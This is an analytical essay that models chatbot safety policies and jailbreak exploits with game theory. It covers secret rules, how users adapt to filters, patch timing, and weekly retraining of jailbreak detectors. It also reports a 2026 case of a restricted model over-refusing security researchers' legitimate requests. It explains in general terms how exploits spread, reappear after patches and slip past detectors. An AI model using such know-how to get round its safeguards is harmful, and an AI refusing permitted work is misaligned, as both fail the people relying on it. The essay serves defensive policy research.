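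They also tested models that anticipated manipulation. In earlier trials, they had paid people to change particular habits and measured how much those habits changed. Participants found it easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and simple measures such as average call length were easier to shift than complex ones such as how much call length varied. The models that took account of these differences lost only about 8 percent from disclosure. So secrecy had some value, but much less for a rule based on things that were hard to fake. For a chatbot, the wording of a request is probably much easier to change than the long-term behaviour of an account. This suggests that a policy based on wording has more to lose from disclosure, though nobody has measured this in the same way.

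In theory, keeping a rule secret can even make decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. The paper finds that a small misunderstanding of the rule can cause many errors, because people who adapt to a rule all aim for its boundary.

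The school that wanted children from homes with more than 100 books set its bar at 150 to allow for the books families would buy. If it keeps the bar secret and families believe it is 148, those with 101 to 147 books buy just enough to reach 148, and those with 148 or 149 buy nothing. The school then rejects every qualified family that started with fewer than 150 books, even though families were wrong about only two values, 148 and 149.

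In an experiment with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping rules secret can disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. People also work together to uncover secret rules. In Germany, a project collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit-scoring system.

Secrecy can also leave people responding to outdated rules. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider a decision-maker who changes the rule over time. People see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, or in other cases by the number of different kinds of people who can make themselves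 look the same. These are bounds for the least favourable sequence of people, so typical results could be much better.

The harm from confusion about a safety policy depends heavily on who is confused. In the school example, the people who adapt and still fail are qualified, so their failure counts as an error. But when someone's exploit fails because they misjudged a filter, the developer gets what it wanted. Opacity therefore mainly harms people with permitted requests who are trying to phrase them so that the system won't refuse. A developer could reduce this harm by explaining what it permits without explaining how its filters work.

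### Partial disclosure

A developer can also reveal part of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies decision-makers who announce several possible rules and privately use one. In the paper's example, a company announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for both, and some will decide it isn't worth the effort.

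In a simulation designed to suit the method, a rule that ignored gaming was 62.9 percent accurate, and a fully disclosed rule that anticipated it was 88.4 percent accurate. Announcing two possible rules without saying which applied raised accuracy to 94.5 percent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 percent. Hiding which of several tests applies can raise the best achievable accuracy above what it would be without gaming, but hiding only the threshold cannot. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately.

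These results assume that people adapt only if they are certain to pass under every announced rule. That might be reasonable for someone who has a single interview, but a chatbot user doesn't need certainty if they can easily keep trying until an exploit works. Ambiguity would help more if failed attempts were penalized, for example by counting towards a suspension.

### Secrecy when users copy each other

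Most of this research assumes that people work out a response to whatever they know about the rule. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) describes a simulation of 100 people and a bank in which people can also imitate each other. Applicants can improve their finances or fake an improvement, which takes less effort, and the bank is more likely to detect larger fakes. The researchers varied how accurately the bank told rejected applicants where the threshold was, and counted how many more unqualified people it then accepted.

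Accurate feedback increased that number, because applicants near the threshold faked exactly as much as they needed to. With vague feedback, some overestimated the threshold and gave up, while others faked too little to reach it. But when the bank was good at detecting fakes, accurate feedback did no harm.

Imitation reduced the number of successful fakes. Imitators in this model combine their own best response with the average change that a random group of others made, whether or not it worked. People near the threshold copy those who are too far away to try, so they fake too little. People far away copy small fakes that don't get them over the threshold. But when somebody posts a complete exploit because it worked, anyone who pastes it gets the whole benefit, however far they were from finding it themselves. The result therefore gives a developer little reason to expect imitation to protect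 its policy.

When people copy working exploits, secrecy mainly affects the first user, because others can copy the exploit without understanding the filter. In the earlier example with both discovery and copying, the exploit reached half the population after 3.8 time units. If secrecy made discovery ten times rarer, that would take 5.0 time units. The delay could be useful, but secrecy doesn't change the exploit's payoff, so it doesn't make plain use more stable.

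Keeping sanctions secret can be counterproductive, because the risk of being sanctioned deters only people who know about it. A developer can announce that it closes accounts for using exploits, and roughly how often, without revealing how it detects the exploits.

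## What happens when developers adapt to users as well?

A developer who sees users adapting will usually change the policy, and users will then adapt to the new one. Assuming a fixed policy, or a single developer who commits to one in advance, is therefore a simplification. When both sides adapt, the outcome can depend on which side adapts faster, and adapting faster isn't always an advantage.

The most complete account of this process is Couto and colleagues' bank-lending model, in which both loan applicants and lenders adapt. Lenders do so by copying whichever lending rule earns more.

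### Lenders and applicants who adapt to each other

Each lender in the model is either moderate, with a medium bar for granting a loan, or strict, with a high one. Couto and colleagues leave out lenders who accept everybody because a moderate lender always does at least as well. Qualified applicants would already repay a loan. They can apply as they are or *adapt*, which means paying to strengthen an application that was already good enough. Unqualified applicants would not repay a loan as they are. They can *fake* better finances or *improve* their finances.

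A lender gains ρ if the borrower repays the loan, loses λ if the borrower doesn't, and gets nothing from a rejection. A loan is worth *b* to the applicant. Adapting and improving both cost *c*<sub>I</sub>, and faking costs a smaller amount, *c*<sub>F</sub>. Each cell of the table lists the lender's payoff first and the applicant's second.

| | Qualified, doesn't adapt | Qualified, adapts | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
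|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | ρ, *b* | ρ, *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> | −λ, *b* − *c*<sub>F</sub> | ρ, *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> |
| Strict lender | 0, 0 | ρ, *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> | 0, −*c*<sub>F</sub> | 0, −*c*<sub>I</sub> |

Moderate lenders can't detect fakes. Strict lenders can, but they also turn away qualified applicants who haven't adapted and unqualified ones who have improved.

Let *m* be the share of lenders who are moderate, *n* the share of qualified applicants who don't adapt, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants who fake. A fraction *p*<sub>G</sub> of all applicants are qualified, and lenders adapt *r* times as fast as applicants. The three replicator equations are

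d*m*/d*t* = *r* *m*(1 − *m*)[ρ − ρ*p*<sub>G</sub>(1 − *n*) − (λ + ρ)(1 − *p*<sub>G</sub>)*f*],

d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*)[*c*<sub>I</sub> − *b*(1 − *m*)],

d*f*/d*t* = *f*(1 − *f*)(*c*<sub>I</sub> − *c*<sub>F</sub>).

As before, the last factor in each equation is a difference in payoff. In the second equation, adapting has the higher payoff when the share of strict lenders, 1 − *m*, is greater than *c*<sub>I</sub>/*b*. The third equation doesn't depend on the lenders, because any given lender makes the same decision for fakers and improvers. Faking always spreads because it has a lower cost than improving.

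### Accurate decisions at honest applicants' expense

In the paper's main example, half the applicants are qualified, both sides adapt equally fast, and the payoffs are ρ = 10, λ = 50, *b* = 50, *c*<sub>I</sub> = 5 and *c*<sub>F</sub> = 1. Couto and colleagues tried 8,000 evenly spaced starting points, and all of them led to a state where every lender is strict, every qualified applicant adapts and every unqualified applicant fakes.

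The lenders make no mistakes in this state, since they lend to the qualified half and reject the rest. But each qualified applicant has paid 5 to prove a qualification they already had. The paper defines social cost as the share of qualified applicants who do this, which is 100 percent here. A lender that measured only the accuracy of its decisions would not detect this cost.

The fakers also keep paying for fakes that never work, because the model doesn't include the option of doing nothing. According to the paper's appendix, adding that option would make them stop faking without affecting lenders or qualified applicants.

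There can also be a second stable state, in which all lenders are moderate, no qualified applicant adapts and all unqualified applicants fake. Moderate lenders then earn ρ*p*<sub>G</sub> from qualified applicants and lose λ(1 − *p*<sub>G</sub>) to fakers, on average per applicant, while a strict lender would earn nothing because nobody has adapted. Moderation survives if the gain exceeds the loss, which means

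*p*<sub>G</sub> > λ/(λ + ρ).

With the payoffs above, the moderate state requires more than 83 percent of applicants to be qualified. At 85 percent, 15 percent of starting points lead to the moderate state and the rest still lead to the strict one. Doubling ρ to 20 lowers the threshold to 71 percent and raises the moderate state's share of starting points to 30 percent. Lenders then earn enough from honest customers to accept the losses from fakes, even though they are no better at catching them.

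### Better detection and better explanations

In the second scenario, moderate lenders can detect every fake. Unqualified applicants then do better to improve once more than 8 percent of lenders are moderate, because the extra cost of improving, 4, is 8 percent of the value of a loan. From 96 percent of starting points, the population reaches a state that is good for everyone, in which all lenders are moderate, no qualified applicant has to adapt, and all unqualified applicants improve. The burden on qualified applicants can still rise for a while before the strict lenders disappear.

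Judging by the payoffs, the remaining 4 percent seem to get stuck when all qualified applicants have adapted and all unqualified ones are faking. Both kinds of lender then lend to exactly the same people and earn the same. If fewer than 8 percent of lenders are moderate, nothing increases their number and applicants have no incentive to improve.

Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection unrealistic, so their third scenario relies on *algorithmic recourse*, which means telling rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. Moderate lenders again miss all fakes, but strict lenders now explain their decisions and accept unqualified applicants who improve.

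If every strategy starts with an equal share, about 65 percent of lenders end up strict. All unqualified applicants improve, but all qualified applicants still have to adapt. Both kinds of lender then accept everybody and earn the same, so their shares stop changing.

If most lenders start moderate and few applicants fake, the population cycles instead. Unqualified applicants notice that faking usually works and do it more. Moderate lenders lose money, so some lenders become strict. Faking then becomes less worthwhile, and applicants go back to improving. But strict lenders also miss the qualified applicants, who haven't adapted, so moderate lending recovers and the cycle repeats.

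With the main example's numbers, the cycles center on 92 percent moderate lenders and 20 percent faking among the unqualified. Strict lenders average about 8 percent, below the 10 percent at which adapting would be worthwhile, so qualified applicants end up with no burden. A lender that saw faking rise for several months might conclude that its rule was failing, even though faking had risen and fallen this way before. The cycles occur only if *p*<sub>G</sub> is below λ/(λ + ρ). Above that threshold, the state with moderate lenders and universal faking is stable again.

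### Why adapting faster can backfire

Couto and colleagues found that adapting faster can hurt lenders. They tested this in the first scenario with 85 percent qualified applicants and ρ = 20. When lenders adapted as fast as applicants, 30 percent of starting points led to the moderate state with universal faking, where lenders earn 9.5 per applicant, compared with 17 in the strict state. When lenders adapted five times as fast as applicants, 52 percent of starting points led to the moderate state.

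The payoffs show why. If all unqualified applicants are faking, lenders and qualified applicants face this game, again with the lender's payoff first:

| | Qualified applicants don't adapt | Qualified applicants adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | 9.5, 50 | 9.5, 45 |
| Strict lender | 0, 0 | 17, 45 |

Lenders would like to stay strict and have applicants adapt, while applicants would like to change nothing and have lenders relax. A lender does better by being moderate as long as more than 44 percent of qualified applicants haven't adapted, and an applicant does better by adapting unless more than 90 percent of lenders are moderate.

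Suppose half the lenders are moderate and most qualified applicants haven't adapted yet. Lenders are relaxing their rules and applicants are adapting to them, and the side that changes faster gets the outcome it likes less. If both change equally fast, the equations lead to the moderate state only if more than about 96 percent of qualified applicants start out unadapted. If lenders change five times as fast, 75 percent is enough. Fast lenders relax because strictness is losing them good customers now, while slower lenders would have stayed strict until the customers adapted.

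Biologists call this the Red King effect. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that when two species cooperate but prefer different arrangements, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which species in conflict must keep evolving just to hold their position.

*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) explains that even when both sides gain from coordinating, slowness can help or hurt, depending on what each side earns when coordination fails. The paper's own model adds chance and occasional random changes of strategy. Over long periods, populations in this model move back and forth between the two arrangements, and where they started stops mattering. If the two sides differ only in how often they update, speed then has no effect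 on which arrangement prevails. So the increase from 30 to 52 percent affects where a population goes first, but perhaps not where it spends most of its time.

Veller and colleagues found that faster evolution helps in purely antagonistic interactions, such as those between hosts and parasites. A developer is probably in both situations at once. Retraining a detector against new exploits is a conflict, so speed should help. Settling how much inconvenience honest users will accept is closer to the lending game, where adapting quickly can be a disadvantage.

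### When a fast decision-maker does better

Zrnic and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about updating quickly. The side that updates more slowly, like the spammers in their example, has to plan for the other's reaction, which makes it the leader of the Stackelberg game. A decision-maker who updates much faster than people do therefore ends up at the equilibrium in which people lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in linear and logistic regression, two standard prediction methods, neither side does worse at this equilibrium than when the decision-maker leads, and sometimes both do better.

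A simple version of their linear example has one feature whose true weight in the prediction is 1, and people can freely inflate it by up to 2 units. If the decision-maker leads, people inflate the feature as much as they can. The best weight for the model is then only 0.2, so people raise their predicted outcome by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If people lead, they inflate the feature by only 1, because inflating it more would lower its weight so much that they would gain less. The weight is then 0.5 and people gain 0.5. The decision-maker benefits too, since the avoidable part of its error falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If people can't inflate the feature by more than 1 unit, it makes no difference who leads. The example also depends on the model having no constant term, because a constant term could cancel out inflation that is the same for everyone.

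Applying the same reasoning to the lending game brings the two papers closer together. If lenders lead, they are strict, because applicants will adapt and lenders will earn 17 instead of 9.5. If qualified applicants lead, they refuse to adapt, because lenders will relax and the applicants will get 50 instead of 45. A fast lender becomes the follower, and in this game the follower does worse. So in both models, a faster decision-maker moves the outcome towards what users want, but whether that also suits the decision-maker depends on the payoffs. In the regression example, people who lead manipulate less, while in the lending game unqualified applicants fake regardless of who leads.

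Couto and colleagues suggest that the difference also arises because they model a whole population of lenders instead of a single decision-maker. Their applicants also copy each other without anticipating how lenders will react. Speed therefore changes which state each starting point leads to, but not which states are stable. In the game above, even infinitely fast lenders would end up strict if fewer than 44 percent of qualified applicants were unadapted at the start.

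### What carries over to a chatbot

Applying the lending model to AI safety requires interpretation. The qualified applicants would be users with permitted requests, and a false refusal would be like a strict lender rejecting a qualified applicant. These users adapt by rewording their requests, explaining their purpose or proving who they are.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable, a restricted public version of Mythos, its model with advanced cybersecurity skills. According to cnBeta's Chinese-language news report *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), security researchers complained that Fable refused almost anything related to their field, including help reading a blog post. One of them, Matt Suiche, said that even a request to write secure code could count as cybersecurity work, and that the safeguards seemed to depend heavily on keywords. When a request triggered the safeguards,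 a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the conversation.

Anthropic also had a verification programme through which security professionals could apply to use Claude with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI had a similar one. Applying is a clear example of adapting, since people with legitimate work make an extra effort to show that it is legitimate. We can't tell from the complaints how common false refusals were, because people who had no trouble had little reason to post.

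Suiche thought it reasonable to start with strict safeguards and relax them later. The lending model gives some reason to doubt that the relaxation would happen by itself, because once all qualified applicants have adapted, strictness no longer costs the lender anything. Similarly, a developer whose professional users have all gone through verification will hear fewer complaints about its filters, although the filters still burden newcomers and people who don't qualify for verification.

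The closest equivalent of recourse is a safe alternative answer, where the system explains what it can help with and provides that instead of simply refusing. Someone who asked how to break into a network might get help with securing their own. But in the lending model, people who improve get the whole loan, whereas a safe alternative is usually worth less to the user than the original request. If the alternative were worth 20, compared with 50 for the full loan, and the other numbers stayed the same, people would prefer it to faking only if more than 68 percent of lenders were strict, up from 8 percent. Safe alternatives should therefore work best for users whose real aim is mostly harmless.

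The lending model differs from AI deployment in other ways too. An applicant who improves becomes able to repay, but someone who wants to hurt people doesn't become harmless by accepting a different answer. Strict lenders in the model catch every fake, while even strict AI filters let some exploits through. The model also assumes a large population of lenders who copy the most profitable rule, but only a few companies develop leading AI systems.

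The size of the possible harm also matters. If the harm from one bad answer is 1,000 times the benefit of a good one, the condition for a stable moderate policy becomes *p*<sub>G</sub> > 1,000/1,001, so more than 99.9 percent of such requests must be legitimate. That might be true of questions about household chemicals but not of requests for working attack code. A developer who applied the same strictness to both would get at least one of them wrong.

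### When users decide how closely to watch the developer

Users can also put pressure on developers by checking whether a product is safe and dropping it if it isn't. *Trust or Check?* models this as a repeated game in which trust means checking less often. A developer offers either a safe product, which costs *c* extra to make, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty *v* from regulators. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or follow one of three strategies that involve checking, at a cost of ε per check. The first is to check every round and adopt only if the product was safe last time. The other two start the same way, but one switches to occasional checks after several safe rounds in a row, and the other after several unsafe rounds in a row.

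The researchers found three simple long-run outcomes.

| Users | Developers | Stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | Unsafe | Unsafe products harm their users |
| Everybody adopts without checking | Unsafe | Unsafe products still benefit their users, and *v* < *c* |
| Everybody adopts without checking | Safe | *v* > *c* |

The penalty condition arises because safe and unsafe products sell equally well when nobody checks, so a developer compares only the cost of safety with the expected penalty. But a sufficient penalty doesn't guarantee the good outcome. If unsafe products harm their users, the first outcome is also stable when *v* > *c*, and a population that has stopped using AI may not start again.

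Checking by users can make up for a weak penalty for a time. In the paper's simulations, each adoption earns the developer 4, safety costs 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and each game lasts ten rounds. With users who never check, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round and an unsafe one earns 3.9. With users who check, an unsafe developer makes a sale only in the first round, so it averages 0.39 a round. If everyone either checks or always adopts, a safe developer therefore earns more than an unsafe one once a little over 11 percent of users check.

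Checking seems pointless once all products are safe. Users who never check then save the cost of checking, and others copy them until developers can get away with unsafe products. In simulations with a low checking cost, developers quickly became safe. With a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and with a cost of 1, developers turned unsafe and users gave up on the product. Since the penalty in these runs is smaller than the cost of safety, universal trust in safe products isn't stable at any positive checking cost. A low checking cost may only delay the decline, because users gain less when they stop checking.

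The researchers repeated the analysis with users and developers who learned by trial and error instead of copying others. When they experimented more, safe products remained common at higher checking costs, because experimenting kept some users checking even when it didn't seem worthwhile. With a checking cost of 2 and a random choice one time in ten, 56 percent of developers still offered safe products.

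Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found similar cycles in a model where users rely on media reports about developers. Users can pay for an accurate outlet or follow a free one that is right only half the time. Accurate reporting makes safe development profitable, but users then stop paying for the reporting and unsafe products return. The starting point can determine the outcome. In one example, cooperation continued in cycles when half of the developers started out safe but collapsed when 45 percent did. In a similar example, 38.6 percent of more than a million starting states ended with unsafe products that nobody used.

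These models assume that unsafe products harm their users, or at best benefit them as much as safe ones do. This is an important gap for safety policies that exploits are meant to defeat, because someone who wants what a policy withholds is better off with a product that doesn't withhold it. If such users check products and switch to the ones they prefer, they reward the unsafe developer. Vigilant users can punish a company that leaks their data or gives them bad medical advice, but they have much less reason to punish one whose product helps other people commit fraud.

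### Can a strict policy survive if users can leave?

Neither of the two main models includes a rival that users can switch to. Applicants in the lending model meet lenders at random, so a strict lender never loses a customer to a moderate one. Lenders compete only in that they copy whoever earns more. Users in *Trust or Check?* can stop using AI, but the paper leaves competition between developers to future research. An example with invented numbers can show how a rival might change the outcome.

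In the earlier example, an exploit works half the time and obtains something worth 10, so its payoff is 3 after effort and sanctions, while plain use yields 1. If a weaker rival openly provides a version worth 4, and the burden of switching lowers its payoff to 2, users will stay and use the exploit. If the developer then improves its filter so that the exploit works only a quarter of the time, the exploit's payoff drops to 0.5 and these users switch to the rival. The exploit will disappear from the developer's logs, but the users will still obtain 4, compared with an average of 5 before, so the stricter policy will have reduced what they obtain by only a fifth.

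The strict policy stays stable after this kind of exit. If anything, it becomes easier to maintain, because the people most interested in exploits have gone. But it becomes less useful to society, by an amount that depends on what the rival can do. If the rival's version were worth only 2.5, switching would yield 0.5 and the users would settle for plain use. Strictness therefore achieves little if a laxer system can do the same thing, and it achieves more the further the developer's system is ahead of any alternative.

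Honest users can also leave, which can undermine a policy in a different way. Of 1,000 users, suppose 850 have permitted requests and 150 don't. If false refusals drive away 60 percent of the first group and none of the second, the share of users with permitted requests falls from 85 to 69 percent. In the lending example with ρ = 20, a moderate policy is stable only above 71 percent, so the developer could no longer sustain one. A strict policy would then be necessary because its own false refusals had driven away the users who made a more lenient policy possible. If 60 percent of the exploit seekers left instead, the share would rise to 93 percent and a moderate policy would become easier to sustain.

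Losing customers also raises the penalty needed to keep a developer safe. Suppose two developers each earn *b*<sub>c</sub> from their users, and one that is stricter than its rival loses a fraction *l* of them to it. Safety then pays only if

*v* > *c* + *lb*<sub>c</sub>,

whether the other developer is strict or lax. With earnings of 4 and a safety cost of 0.5, losing a tenth of users raises the necessary penalty from 0.5 to 0.9. A penalty that would be sufficient for a monopolist can therefore be too small for a developer with a laxer competitor. If a regulator can penalize only one of the two, the other can gain users by staying lax.

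The developer can also try to reduce *l* without relaxing the policy for everyone. One way is verified access, which gives professionals what they need while the filters stay in place for other users. Another is to pass a blocked request to a weaker model, as Fable did, so that users get some answer and plain use keeps part of its value. Both measures make sense for a developer worried about losing honest users, but a developer with no competitors might also adopt them to make its product more useful.

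The Fable episode is evidence that strict safeguards frustrated some professional users in 2026, but cnBeta gives no figures for how many moved to another system. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people across several systems before and after one system changed its safeguards. A single developer can't do this with its own logs, because they don't show whether a user who stopped trying an exploit gave up or now gets the answer from a competitor.

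## Can patching and retraining keep up with spreading exploits?

A policy doesn't have to withstand every exploit if the developer can patch each one before many people adopt it. Suppose 0.1 percent of interested users have an exploit, and the ratio of exploit use to plain use grows at a rate of 0.5 a day, doubling about every 33 hours. For 10,000 interested users, the table shows the exploit's share when the patch arrives and its total use up to then, measured in user-days (one person using the exploit for one day).

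| Day of the patch | Exploit's share | User-days so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.45% | 70 |
| 7 | 3.2% | 630 |
| 14 | 52% | 14,800 |
| 21 | 97% | 72,400 |

A patch on day 14 takes less than five times as long as one on day 3, but the exploit is used more than 200 times as much before it arrives. About four fifths of that use happens in the last four days. These results depend heavily on the growth rate, which is invented. At 0.1 a day, the share on day 14 would be only 0.4 percent, and a two-week patch would be fast enough.

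Some exploit users also move to a new version after a patch instead of becoming plain users again. In Shen and colleagues' tests, slight changes restored much of the success of blocked prompts, and people who have used one version know where to look for the next. Suppose a new version appears as soon as the developer patches the old one, and a tenth of the old version's users move to it. While the exploit is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 0.1 × *e*^(0.5*T*), where *T* is the number of days until the patch. The share shrinks from round to round only if *T* is below 4.6 days. With patches every three days, it falls by more than half each round, and with weekly patches it more than triples. If half of the users moved to the new version, the developer would have to patch within 1.4 days to make the share shrink.

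Software security research provides some evidence of how often a patched system can still be exploited. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and later succeeded. After the defender stopped the original exploit, at least one other tested exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18 percent. Chatbot users have a harder task than these attackers did because they can't read a developer's patch. The rounds also weren't independent trials, since they came from continuing sessions. Still, a developer who tests a patch only against the exploit that prompted it can easily overestimate how well the patch works.

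### Retraining a detector every week

Retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so developers often screen requests with a smaller model that they can update faster. Piet and colleagues tested how well such a detector could keep up with the jailbreaks of 2023. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests, dated from February to December. The benign requests come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come mainly from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet's team relabelled.

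The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated choices among 76 exploits from the website where users voted. For each day, the researchers drew ten choices, each equally likely to come from a "novice" or an "experienced" user. Novices want something that works and mostly encounter well-known exploits, so their probability of picking an exploit is proportional to its net votes. Experienced users follow trends, so their probability is proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. If exploit A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while B has 100 and gains nine a day, novices choose A 75 percent of the time and experienced users choose B 90 percent of the time.

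Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the proportion of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. They also tried retraining the detector every week, using the current version's classifications of that week's requests as training labels. When both detectors were set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of benign requests, the unchanged one missed about 4 percent of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3 percent. Labelling every request by hand gave no better result.

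At these rates, if 1,000 out of a million requests contained an exploit, the unchanged detector would miss about 42 of them and the retrained one about 3. Each would also wrongly flag about 1,000 permitted requests, roughly half of everything it flagged. Even a low false positive rate can cause many false refusals when exploits are rare.

A detector retrained on its own labels also learns from its labeling mistakes. The method worked because the detector started out accurate and the exploits changed slowly. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector only one week of initial data and allowed it to flag 1 percent of benign requests, it caught 97.5 percent of jailbreaks with weekly retraining on its own labels, slightly fewer than the 98.0 percent caught by a detector that they never retrained. With hand labels, it caught 99.8 percent.

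The change is slow partly because of how the simulation works. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get round it. In their data, blocking an exploit doesn't reduce its votes, so the simulated novices keep choosing it. Real users would have reason to switch. Suppose the 0.3 percent of jailbreak attempts that the detector misses all use the same exploit, and its odds against the blocked exploits grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a day. That exploit would account for 9 percent of attempts after a week and half of them after 12 days. Weekly retraining wouldn't help if the detector kept labelling the exploit as benign, because each new version would learn to let it through.

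The detector also did badly against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10 percent of one kind and 14 percent of the other. Raj and Deb similarly worry that defences trained only against the best-known attack may stay fragile against a different one.

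To find unfamiliar exploits, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what an exploit does. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system separates the reusable part of the request from the harmful question, then tries the reusable part with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the request as a jailbreak. The system caught 51 and 79 percent of the successful new attacks. On the 2023 data, it caught 95.9 percent of successful jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1 percent of benign requests. This made it less accurate than the weekly detector on familiar exploits. It could supply the correct labels that self-training lacks, but only after an exploit has worked at least once.

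### How retraining changes who uses the system

Retraining responds to the mix of users, but it can also change that mix. Saig and Rosenfeld model several groups of users, each with its own fixed type of data. The developer trains a classifier on the current mix, and a group grows if the classifier is more accurate for it than for the average user, for example because satisfied users invite others.

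If the developer trains the classifier only once, these payoffs are constant, so the best-served group takes over. The system's average accuracy rises even though the classifier hasn't improved, because the users it served badly become a smaller share of the population.

Retraining makes it possible for groups to coexist, but the balance can be unstable. Suppose a developer can choose between two classifiers. One is right 90 percent of the time for group A and 60 percent for group B, and the other has these figures reversed. If A makes up 55 percent of users, the first classifier is more accurate overall, at 76.5 percent against 73.5. The developer deploys it, A grows, and every later retraining leads to the same choice. If A starts at 45 percent, B takes over instead. The groups can coexist only at exactly half each, and any small change in their shares leads to one taking over.

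Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this holds for any ideal learner, one that always finds the most accurate classifier available to it. For any classifier, average accuracy is a straight-line function of the groups' shares. The ideal learner picks the highest of these lines, so its accuracy follows a curve that bends upwards, like the V in the example. The groups' accuracies are the slopes of this curve, so the population moves uphill as the better-served groups grow. The curve peaks at its ends, where only one group is left. A mix of groups can balance at the bottom of the V, but that balance is unstable.

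Imperfections in real learning algorithms can make coexistence stable. Many algorithms minimize a convenient substitute for the error rate, which can bias them against rarer kinds of cases. If two groups push this bias in opposite directions, each can benefit from the other's presence. A group that grows then loses more from the other's decline than it gains from its own growth, so the mix returns to balance. Saig and Rosenfeld also prove that stable coexistence is possible for an algorithm that memorizes its training data, errors included. If the two groups' data contain errors in different places, training on one group can produce better predictions for the other.

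The researchers tested these ideas on images and simulated how the groups' shares changed. In one test, the groups were ordinary photographs and their mirror images. A mix of both gave 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 92.6 percent for either alone, but the mix was unstable. In the other test, the groups contained different proportions of odd and even handwritten digits, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the digits. The network memorized most of these errors, and the groups settled into a stable mix.

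A developer who wants to keep an unstable mix can train as if the shares had moved the other way. If the target is half each and A has grown to 60 percent, the developer weights the data as if A had 40 percent. In the example with two classifiers, training then selects the classifier that favours B, and B's share recovers. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this adjustment makes the mix stable for an ideal learner.

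The results apply to honest users of a chatbot, who want the policy to classify their requests correctly. If a filter serves doctors badly, some will leave, the next round of training data will contain fewer medical questions, and the filter may get even worse at handling them. The result reverses for people who use exploits, because they benefit from the policy's errors.

The same model applies when A and B are two exploits and the two classifiers are detectors, each of which catches a different exploit 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If the developer keeps the detector that is better at A, users move to B and the detection rate falls to 60 percent. If the developer retrains, the more common exploit becomes riskier, so people switch to the other. The half-and-half mix is now stable, with 75 percent detection on average. Saig and Rosenfeld don't treat this case, but their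 argument covers it with the sign changed. Users now move down the V, towards the mix that is hardest for the best available detector. Retraining still raises detection by 15 percentage points, but a developer who tested it while nearly everyone used A would measure about 90 percent and overestimate the long-run rate.

### Cycles between a policy and its users

So far, the retrained detector has responded immediately to the mix of users. If the developer adjusts the policy gradually, users and policy can keep changing in response to each other.

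Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, model people who share a resource such as a pasture. In their model, people gain more by overgrazing while grass is plentiful, so overgrazing spreads until the pasture is bare. They then gain more by restraint, so restraint spreads and the grass recovers, which makes overgrazing advantageous again. The model combines the replicator equation with a second equation for the state of the pasture.

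For an AI system, the policy's leniency can take the place of the grass. Let *m* be the policy's strictness, from 0 to 1. Suppose the exploit's advantage over plain use is 2 under the most lenient policy and −2 under the strictest, and the developer tightens the policy whenever the exploit's share *x* is above 20 percent and relaxes it whenever *x* is below. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 4*m*),

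d*m*/d*t* = *k* *m*(1 − *m*)(*x* − 0.2),

where *k* is how fast the developer reacts. Apart from the names and numbers, this is a simple version of the model that Weitz and colleagues study. It has a resting point at a share of 20 percent and a strictness of one half. From any other mixed starting point, the share and the strictness go round in a closed loop forever.

If the exploit's share starts at 1 percent and strictness at one half, the developer first relaxes the policy. The exploit spreads to 65 percent before the policy is strict enough to stop it, then falls back to 1 percent. With *k* = 1, this cycle takes about 19 time units. A developer who reacts four times as fast completes it in about 10, but the exploit still peaks at 65 percent and averages 20 percent over each cycle. Strictness now swings between 0.12 and 0.88 instead of 0.28 and 0.72. In this model, reacting faster makes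 the policy more erratic for honest users without lowering the exploit's peak or average share.

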